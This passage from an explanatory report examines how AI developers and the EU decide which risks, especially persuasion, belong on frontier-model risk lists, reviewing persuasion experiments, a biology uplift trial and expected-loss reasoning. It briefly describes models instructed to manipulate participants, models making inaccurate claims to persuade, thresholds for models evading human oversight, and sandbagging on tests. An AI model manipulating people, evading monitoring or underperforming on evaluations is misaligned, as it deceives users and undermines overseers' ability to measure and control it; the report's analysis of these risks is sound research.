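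The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both AI conditions. In one, they told it to use specific manipulative techniques ("explicit steering"). In the other, they did not, and told it not to deceive or invent facts. They counted a belief as strengthened if a participant moved at least halfway from the starting view to the nearer end of the scale, and as flipped if the participant crossed the midpoint towards the model's side. The table shows the share of eligible participants who changed in each way, calculated from the study's published counts.

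| Topic and change | Cards | AI, no instruction to manipulate | AI, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. Each group's odds are the number of people who changed divided by the number who did not, and the ratio is the AI group's odds divided by the card group's. The largest ratio was 4.76, for strengthened beliefs about investments when the model had instructions to manipulate. That figure should be read with caution because, as the table shows, the model strengthened a smaller share of beliefs in finance than in health, but the finance cards strengthened so few that the ratio was higher.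 The researchers acknowledge that differences in the cards may explain part of the gap between topics.

Effects on behaviour were smaller. In the policy study, 39 per cent of participants who spoke to the model with no instruction to manipulate agreed to sign a petition supporting its position, compared with 34 per cent of those who read cards. The effect on donations was not statistically significant. In the finance study, 62 per cent of those who spoke to the manipulative version put some of a small bonus into their chosen investment, compared with 52 per cent of those who read cards. Neither AI version significantly changed behaviour in the health study.

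Instructing the model to manipulate people greatly changed what it wrote but usually had only a modest effect on what they did. In the policy study, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one manipulative technique with the instruction and 8.8 per cent without it. Yet the two versions changed beliefs about policy at statistically indistinguishable rates. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, and blaming an out-group with more. The counts come from an AI judge that was about 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent accurate on a harder set. Even so, a company that only counts manipulative phrases would probably misjudge how persuasive its model is.

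Google's threshold is harder to apply for the same reason. The researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot distinguish manipulation from ordinary argument. Much of the effect appeared when the model had instructions not to deceive anyone, so a model could score highly without manipulating people in Google's sense.

These studies weaken the claim that companies cannot test persuasion before release, since Google did so with a few hundred people. But they don't provide a way to infer severe harm from a change of opinion in an experiment. Ethics rules prevented the researchers from causing real losses, and they did not study effects on whole societies or the use of models to write propaganda for others to spread. Google also could not assume that a result in one country would hold in another, because 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries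 showed significant differences.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that want to follow the EU code. In it, a model reaches the tier for cyber offence if it can solve problems that take a typical expert eight hours, with a 50% success rate. For manipulation, METR left a note in place of a threshold, saying that somebody should define a measurable tier.

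Whether a company lists a risk is also weak evidence of how its models currently behave. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, examined whether models would try to argue people into extreme positions. It found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main frameworks did not cover persuasion, had improved, while Google's had got worse. However, the test measures whether models try to persuade, not whether they succeed, and Google's threshold applies only once a model is judged capable of severe harm.

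### Quieter changes to Google's list

Google also changed how it treats models that might escape human control. In November 2025 it had two critical levels for this. A model reached the first if it could evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control, and the second if it could do so even while people monitored its outputs. Version 3.1 moved the first to a lower tier, called a tracked level, and removed the second.

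Google's duties became firmer with this change, although the tier names alone suggest a downgrading. Google previously had no explicit rule for accepting the risk at either level. Now a model that reaches the tracked level must undergo periodic risk assessments, and Google must add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable.

In September 2025 Google revised its assessment of CBRN threats to focus on expected real-world harm, but left the name of the alert threshold unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had reached the threshold, but Gemini 3 Pro did not under the new method. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution, so the change had little immediate effect.

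### Google's weapons and surveillance pledge

Google published a separate list, its AI Principles, in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles named applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted those exclusions on 4 February 2025. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior executives, defended the new principles by citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead. The revised text still refers to international law and human rights, but no longer rules out any named application.

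Google released version 2.0 of its safety framework on the same day, but the framework does not replace the pledge. It covers CBRN threats and cyber attacks as misuse by hostile actors, which does not include a conventional weapon built with Google's agreement for a government customer. The old pledge limited what business Google would take on, regardless of how capable a model was, so a test could not have shown it to be unnecessary. Google justified withdrawing it on political and competitive grounds.

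### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if it could not make a model adequately safe. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, weakened that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

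The risk categories largely survived. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 still assessed the models against a threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Version 3.0 did not remove persuasion, because Anthropic had never made commitments about it. According to the GovAI post, the company also made new commitments to publish Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models and to seek outside review of those reports under certain conditions.

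Anthropic told the public more about each risk but promised less about what it would do if the risk became unacceptable. This downgraded every category that the pause had covered, even though the category names changed little.

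## What does the evidence say about harm from AI persuasion?

AI models are now more persuasive than expert humans in controlled text conversations, but there is little evidence that anyone has used this ability to do serious harm. People who debate whether persuasion belongs on a risk list often treat one of these facts as settling the other. Three quantities need to be kept separate: how far a model can shift opinions in an experiment, how often people use models to manipulate others, and how much damage follows. A mediocre model that writes to millions of people could do more harm than a very persuasive one with which nobody discusses anything important.

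### What researchers knew in April 2025

When OpenAI deleted its persuasion category on 15 April 2025, most published research suggested that AI was about as persuasive as ordinary people. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), which had circulated as a preprint since 2023, describes three experiments with 4,829 people. Messages written by language models changed attitudes even on polarised policies such as a carbon tax, and the effects were comparable to those of messages written by people.

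Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had Americans debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 on propositions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were about 82 per cent higher than in debates between two people. Without the details, the odds were about 21 per cent higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

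The journal version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), appeared a month after OpenAI's decision, with 900 participants and nearly the same result. On average, GPT-4 with personal details moved people about a third of a point further on the five-point scale than human opponents did. This was a demanding test, because participants had to argue the side opposite their opponent's, and in the other conditions they tended to become more attached to the side they had argued. *Author Correction* (2026) later reported a calculation error. Once corrected, the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details was no longer statistically significant.

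*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, from a search that ended on 22 May 2025. It found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. The difference was 0.02 when divided by the typical spread of individual results, where zero means the two are equal. Results varied widely between studies, and at least one of the seven appeared too late for OpenAI to have read it before deciding. That study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, preprint, May 2025), found that a Claude model persuaded quiz-takers better than people who were paid to persuade them.

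The persuasion studies available in April 2025 probably underestimated the models because of weak elicitation, though a reader could reasonably have concluded from them that models had done little more than match ordinary people. In four of the seven pooled studies, participants read a single message and could not reply, and three of those four used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old. Salvi and colleagues had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Later experiments found that models' advantage comes largely from how much information they can supply, which this instruction restricted.

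### What later experiments found

The largest experiment was already under way when OpenAI made its decision. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected the data for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) between December 2024 and May 2025, posted the results that July and published them in Science in December. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, then compared their opinions with those of a control group. Conversations with the leading models shifted agreement by 8.6 to 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, which suggests that older studies of single messages missed a good part of the effect. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

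In a direct comparison, the version of GPT-4o from 27 March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from August 2024. The two were the same size and differed only in post-training, the tuning a developer does after a model's initial training. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. The newer version's share of inaccurate claims was also about 12.5 points higher. OpenAI made this update less than three weeks before it stopped tracking persuasion. A company that measures persuasion only when it builds a much larger model would miss a change like this.

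Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small, freely available model much more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change a person's mind most, then sent the reply it ranked highest. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The result partly supports OpenAI's view that society as a whole needs to address persuasion, since one company's release rules cannot stop others from using this technique on their own machines.

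Tailoring arguments to the individual added a surprisingly small 0.4 points on average in this experiment, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence did work, but it also made the most persuasive models less truthful. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under others. David Rand, a co-author, said the models succeed by "providing many factual claims that support their side", according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). That is closer to one-sided advocacy than to the psychological manipulation many people feared.

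Opinions about presidential candidates were harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in Nature, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate it argued for rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The shift reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where people probably had less settled views. Lin and colleagues also ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

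Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", but Vargiu and Nai cite an estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is rough, because a person can warm to a candidate by two points without changing their vote. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the result may not carry over to a real campaign.

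*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first posted in June 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that tested AI models against people who persuade for a living. The AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and randomly chosen online workers by 8.2.

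The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The AI normally answered within a second and wrote nearly 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when it had to write at roughly human length and speed, which also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Persuasive effect followed the number of claims more closely than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up.

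In the last experiment, the AI and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers by about 7 pence. This shows that the AI's advantage extends to a real decision, though one with at most £1 at stake.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

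| Experiment | Public by 15 April 2025? | Participants | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Yes, as a working paper | 900 (820 in the working paper) | Odds of greater agreement 81% higher than with a human opponent, if GPT-4 had personal details | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | No, posted July 2025 | 76,977 | 8.6 to 11.8 points for leading models | 36–42% left after a month (GPT-4o) |
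| Lin and colleagues, as described by Vargiu and Nai | No, December 2025 | Over 2,300 in the US experiment | 2 to 3 points | About a third left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | No, posted June 2026 | 6,923 | 12.9 points among those contacted again | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

On the scale OpenAI used in 2023, these results would probably put current models above Medium, the level of typical human writing, at least in text conversations. Whether they amount to High depends on how many people such conversations can reach. The models are a long way from Critical, the ability to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed the position the AI argued for ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. That is a large difference, but about half the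 opponents still did not support the position, even though doing so only required moving a slider on a screen.

### How people use AI to persuade outside experiments

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that the British government published in February, Bengio and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans in experiments, but that evidence from real-world settings "remains limited". They judged that the evidence for models' ability to produce manipulative content had grown since their previous report in January 2025, and warned that users' growing dependence on AI could make it more persuasive. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, they found limited evidence that malicious actors were using AI to manipulate people or that internet users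 were widely sharing manipulative AI-generated content.

The comparison with non-experts is already out of date, because the experiments with debaters and canvassers came out four months later, but the judgement about real-world evidence has held up better.

Influence operations use AI. State-backed campaigns, including Russian ones, use it to write propaganda faster, translate it and flood online spaces with it, according to SEE Check. In October 2026, OpenAI was still reporting on operations it had disrupted. But these accounts mostly concern the production of content. They show that propagandists find AI convenient, not that audiences believe more of what they read. The same caution applies to the general spread of synthetic material. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) describes such content as prevalent on most social media sites,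 but much of it is made to attract attention or rank high in search results, with no political purpose.

A 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues points to reports that AI systems now exchange messages directly with voters and other people, for both election campaigns and covert influence operations. This is closer to what the experiments tested than earlier uses were. The paper cites a July 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR on campaign text messages, a case study by a company called Convos on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models. None of this evidence existed when OpenAI dropped the category. It is still weak evidence about scale, because Convos has reason to advertise its successes and Anthropic can report only the misuse it catches on its own service.

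### The case that the fears are overblown

Public alarm far exceeds the documented harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84 per cent of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. In another survey, 79 per cent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, called such concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence" and told readers to worry more about humans than about AI systems.

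Their argument goes back to Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), who examined fears in *Misinformation reloaded?* that generative AI would increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation. On quality, they argued that polish can conflict with what producers of misinformation want, such as looking authentic. On personalisation, they argued that better text does not improve the systems that deliver messages to chosen people, and that most recipients do not pay attention to the messages anyway. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, adds that more persuasive AI content was "so far unproven".

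The argument about quantity depends on demand. If people already ignore most of the political material available to them, adding more changes little. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect most people to keep consuming relatively little political news even if AI is everywhere, and think durably changing public opinion on a large scale will remain difficult.

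Later experiments support the scepticism about personalisation. Tailoring added less than half a point, and the best-known result in its favour needed a correction. The claim about persuasive content was fair in 2023 but no longer holds, because experiments have since shown that conversations with AI are more persuasive than conversations with skilled people.

The case also assumes that misinformation consists of articles and posts that compete for the attention of indifferent readers. This describes chatbots less well, because hundreds of millions of people start conversations with them every week, sometimes about politics. Whoever controls a chatbot does not have to find an audience. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues pointed out that developers could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

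### Why strong effects and little visible harm are compatible

Limited reach and fading effects explain much of the gap. If one voter in a hundred has a single conversation like those in the 2026 experiments, and each conversation shifts that voter's attitude by 12.9 points, the average across the electorate moves by about 0.13 points that day. If only 1.9 points remain some months later, the average shift falls to about 0.02 points. No ordinary opinion poll could detect either change. Reach usually matters more than skill because the number of people reached can vary a thousandfold between campaigns, whereas one persuader is rarely more than two or three times as effective as another.

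The reach of AI persuasion is also limited by how much attention people will give it. The policy conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, but the researchers paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues had warned in 2025 that few people may be willing to sustain demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. However, they noted that their own participants stayed for an average of seven exchanges, even though they could have left after two without losing any pay.

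People may also resist an AI they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. In earlier research, labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

The fading of the effects is strong evidence against the idea that a few conversations could permanently change what a population believes. It is much weaker evidence against harms that depend on short-term persuasion. A campaign that contacts voters just before a close election, or a fraudster who needs one bank transfer, does not need the effect to last until the following month. The experiments also do not show what happens when somebody talks to the same persuasive system every day for a year, because they mostly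 measured the effect of a single conversation.

Some harm from AI persuasion may also have gone unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues warn that manipulation is hard to detect. Fact-checkers can find a false article because it is public, but outsiders cannot examine a private conversation. A developer can search the logs of its own service, but not those of a freely available model that somebody has tuned for persuasion and runs on their own computer. Hidden manipulation may still be unlikely, but the absence of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an easily noticed harm, such as a cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

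### Whether the evidence supported removal

The evidence available in April 2025 supported rating persuasion Medium under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a score that allowed a model's release. In a few mostly weak tests, models had been about as persuasive as ordinary people, and nobody had shown that AI persuasion had caused deaths or losses on the scale that OpenAI counts as severe. The evidence did not justify deleting the category, because it showed neither that models were unlikely to become much more persuasive nor that strong persuasion could not lead to severe harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in 2023 that he expected "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". When it deleted the category, OpenAI cited no experiments and relied on its definition of severe harm.

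As of late 2026, evidence about models' persuasive ability has weakened the case for removing persuasion from risk lists, while evidence about harm has changed it only slightly. In one medium, models have outperformed the best human persuaders that researchers have tested, and campaigns have reportedly begun to use AI in that medium. The September 2026 follow-up is the best new evidence for OpenAI's position, because an effect that mostly fades within months looks remediable under OpenAI's criteria. No published evidence shows that a company should have withheld a current model because of its persuasive ability. But the evidence does support testing each major model and publishing the results, especially since a single update to GPT-4o changed its result by more than three points.

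## When does a low measured risk justify dropping a category?

A low measured risk alone, like that of persuasion in April 2025, doesn't justify dropping a category. The category is worth keeping if tracking it could prevent enough harm to justify the effort, which depends on how bad the harm would be and how fast the risk is changing.

### A rule for keeping or dropping

An expected loss is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million, for example, is an expected loss of $1 million. A reasonable rule for risk lists is to keep a category while the expected loss it could avert exceeds the cost of watching it:

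p × L × a > C

Here p is the chance of a severe event over some period if the category did not exist, L is the loss from such an event, a is the share of that loss the category would avert, and C is the cost of monitoring over the same period. Tests of a model mainly help to estimate p.

The loss has to include everything the list's owner cares about. Under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, a stolen election could count as zero loss. Anyone who thinks the election matters in itself has to assign it a rough value or decide by some other method.

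The cost includes salaries, computing time, payments to test subjects, and the value of what the same people could have achieved elsewhere. If a team that costs $5 million could prevent $20 million of expected loss by working on cyber attack risks, the real cost of assigning it to persuasion instead is $20 million.

The share of harm averted depends mostly on early warning. A category helps only if it reveals the danger in time and somebody acts on it. Early warning can make a category valuable even when the present risk is zero. Suppose today's model can do no serious harm, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a successor will be able to within two years. If nobody noticed, there would then be a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion loss, and a warning would halve that chance. Keeping the category would therefore avert $50 million of losses on average, five times the $10 million cost of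 watching for two years at $5 million a year, even though tests of today's model would find nothing.

### What an absence of incidents can show

If no severe event is seen in n independent observations, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability per observation is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who assess the harms of medical treatments, gives the example of a study with 300 participants. If none of them suffers a particular side effect, that side effect might still affect as many as 1 in 100 people.

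Whether such a record justifies dropping a category from a risk list depends on the stakes. In the illustration below, one observation is one model in public use for a year, and monitoring that model for one category costs $5 million. After 300 observations with no severe event, the upper bound on the rate of severe events is 1 per cent.

| Loss from one event | Highest expected loss the record allows, per model per year | Share the category must avert to repay $5 million | Clean observations needed before the bound falls to the cost |
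|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 0.5% | 60,000 |
| $500 million | $5 million | 100% | 300 |
| $10 million | $100,000 | Cannot repay it | Fewer than 30 |

If the record puts the risk at no more than 1%, the owner can drop a category with $10 million at stake, because even perfect prevention would save at most $100,000 on average. The same record is far from enough to drop a category with $100 billion at stake, because prevention could then save as much as $1 billion on average.

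The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule of three can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. Used alone, the rule would also justify spending on every imaginable $100 billion catastrophe. A list therefore also needs a plausibility test, such as the causal pathway that OpenAI requires. But even if there are good grounds for thinking the true rate is a hundred times lower than the bound, the expected loss is still $10 million a year, and a category that averted half of that would break even.

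The calculation assumes that the observations are independent and that the rate stays constant. Neither assumption fits AI well. Three hundred conversations with one model share its strengths and weaknesses, so they are not 300 separate trials of what AI can do. A developer with five models in use for four years has only 20 observations by the definition above, which gives an exact upper bound of about 14 per cent. The rate may also change, because next year's model may be more capable than any of those five.

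The calculation also assumes that investigators would have detected any severe event. If they detect only half of such events, the bound after 300 observations with no detected event doubles to 2 per cent, and if they detect a tenth, it rises to 10 per cent. *Missing data as data* uses burglary to illustrate the problem. If 99 per cent of a city's residents truthfully report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, but the same report from only 10 per cent of them justifies much less confidence. Knowledge of covert influence campaigns resembles the second case because each developer can see only what happens on its own service.

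### How long a reassuring result stays valid

Even a perfect test describes only the model tested. A capability at one tenth of its threshold has to double about 3.3 times to reach it. That takes about 27 months if it doubles every 8 months, and about 13 if it doubles every 4.

A company that tests once a year would have ample notice at the slower rate, because it would find the capability at 28 per cent of the threshold after one year and 80 per cent after two. At the faster rate, it would find the capability at 80 per cent at the first annual test, less than six weeks before it reached the threshold. If its safeguards take six months to build, the company would have needed to start before that test.

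Underestimating the model's ability in the original test shortens the period further. If the testers drew out only half of that ability, the model was at one fifth of the threshold rather than one tenth, and the company loses one doubling time, which is 8 months in the slower case and 4 months in the faster.

These figures assume that testers can express a capability as a fraction of a fixed threshold and that the capability grows at a steady rate. Persuasion fits these assumptions badly, because nobody has put a number on the dangerous level and a single update can sharply raise a model's measured effect, as happened with GPT-4o. If progress slowed, the result would stay valid for longer. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding when to test next than for predicting when a model will become dangerous.

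A low risk measurement can quickly become outdated, as happened in cybersecurity. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It kept both categories, and less than 17 months later it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. If OpenAI had dropped the category because of the earlier result, it would have had no cybersecurity threshold to apply to Astra.

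### A biology trial that found no significant effect

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

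This is close to the comparison OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires, which is whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had little chance of detecting a difference, so it does not show that AI adds little risk. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Given the rate they actually saw, they calculated that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible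 with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but the data still fit a modest benefit better than no benefit.

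The trial offers some reassurance, because it makes a tenfold improvement unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. Whether a smaller improvement is tolerable depends on how much harm attacks would cause. If attacks by novices would cause an expected loss of $100 million a year without AI, and that loss rises in proportion to success at tasks like these, the central estimate would add $42 million a year and the upper end $162 million. Both are far more than a $5 million monitoring cost. Assuming proportionality may be too pessimistic, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a single project. Someone who couldn't do those things would gain little from getting better at cell culture.

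The trial also gives some support to the view that experts exaggerate AI risks. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates for novices of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Both predictions were too high, especially the one for novices with AI. However, Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their result as a worst-case estimate and concluded that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models".

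### When a low result understates the risk

Weak elicitation is the most common reason for a result that is too low. In the biology trial, 40 per cent of the people with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. They had received four hours of general training in using AI. A determined attacker might get more out of the same models, but this is uncertain because participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture.

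To try to imitate a capable attacker, OpenAI tests models at their strongest settings, with the best available supporting software, and in versions that rarely refuse requests on safety grounds. It still regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A low score from a weaker test therefore can't justify dropping a category, because that decision requires knowing the most a model can do and the score only shows a minimum.

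A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform worse than it would in real use. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and lists it as a Research Category. It plans to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true performance. More tests of the same kind do not help, because they would all be wrong for the same reason. Before dropping a category, an owner should check that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use.

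The third problem arises even when the measurement is accurate. A risk can be low only because of safeguards, and those safeguards may exist because the category does. Suppose the required safeguards stop nine in ten severe events, leaving a rate of 0.1 per cent a year. Without them the rate would be 1 per cent, so a list owner who dropped the category because of the low rate could increase the risk tenfold.

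The relevant evidence is a test with the safeguards off, such as OpenAI's pre-mitigation scores from 2023. A list's owner can fairly count safeguards that will remain after it drops the category. For instance, OpenAI kept its ban on political campaigning after removing persuasion from its framework. But OpenAI can change that ban too, so the ban supports removal only while the company keeps and enforces it.

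### The case for shorter lists

A good reason to take a minor risk off a list is that the experts who design and run the tests for it could spend that time on graver risks. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, saying it had set a high bar for severity so that the most severe risks would "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". How much a removal helps depends on whether the freed resources can be used for other risks. Money and computing power can, but an expert in election interference can't simply take over the tests for biological weapons.

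A long list can also make testing superficial. If staff have to report a result for every category before every release, they may choose the easiest test that produces one. Readers then see a reassuring result and assume the risk was tested thoroughly. Including a category on these terms can be worse than leaving it out, because it discourages others from checking.

An institution whose risk list includes many harms that never occur may also lose credibility, which would make it harder to get attention for one that does. The failed forecasts in the biology trial show that experts can overestimate risk. However, OpenAI has not reported that its persuasion category made anyone take its biology warnings less seriously.

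Governments also have to consider the costs for the companies they regulate. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the AI Act in July, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight bodies. It also states that an unclear definition of "safety component" could lead to more systems being classified as high-risk than the danger justifies. The unclear definition is a good reason to narrow a list, because a system whose failure cannot endanger anyone doesn't belong in the high-risk class. Late standards are at most a reason to postpone duties, since they don't reduce the risk.

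Many of these arguments support spending less on a category before they support removing it. An owner could test every second model, share the work with other developers, or have one person review the published research each year. Even the $10 million risk in the table, with a maximum expected loss of $100,000, could justify a $50,000 review that averted more than half the harm. Removal also saves less when another body's rules require the same work, as the EU code does for manipulation.

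### A removal test and an admission test

Unlike OpenAI's framework, the AI Act has a specific rule for deleting a risk. Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 7(3), in the text published by the Council of the European Union, the European Commission may delete an entry only if the AI system concerned "no longer poses any significant risks to fundamental rights, health or safety" and the deletion does not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law.

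To judge the first condition, the Commission has to consider eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm or serious concern, whether those affected can opt out, what protection other laws give them, and how easy it is to reverse a bad outcome. Under the Act, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. OpenAI's criteria, by contrast, exclude slow, remediable harms however much they affect people's rights.

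Article 7(1) sets a separate test for additions. A new use must fall within an area that Annex III already covers, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. A moderate-risk use might fail the tests for both addition and deletion, so the Commission could not add it if it were new or delete it if it were already listed. This is useful because the list doesn't change with every new study, and anyone who wants a change has to justify it.

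OpenAI had criteria for adding a category to its list but none for removing one. In 2025 it applied its five criteria for adding categories to those already on the list, so any doubt about whether researchers could measure persuasion counted against keeping it there. Under a removal test like the EU's, that doubt would have been a reason to keep it, because a company that cannot measure a risk cannot show that the risk has become insignificant.

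The EU's test has drawbacks. Its criteria include the benefits of using a system but not the cost of complying with the rules, so a use with a small but significant risk has to stay on the list even if compliance costs more than the harm it prevents. Legislators may also hesitate to list a new risk if they know it will be very hard to remove.

Article 7(3) also restrains only the Commission. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can narrow the high-risk class through an ordinary law. They did so in July 2026 by specifying that AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows that the same law left Article 7 unchanged. The article also does not cover the systemic risks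 of general-purpose models, such as harmful manipulation. Chemical regulators have more experience with formal removals, including those of saccharin and several air pollutants, which a later section describes.

### What a sound removal would publish

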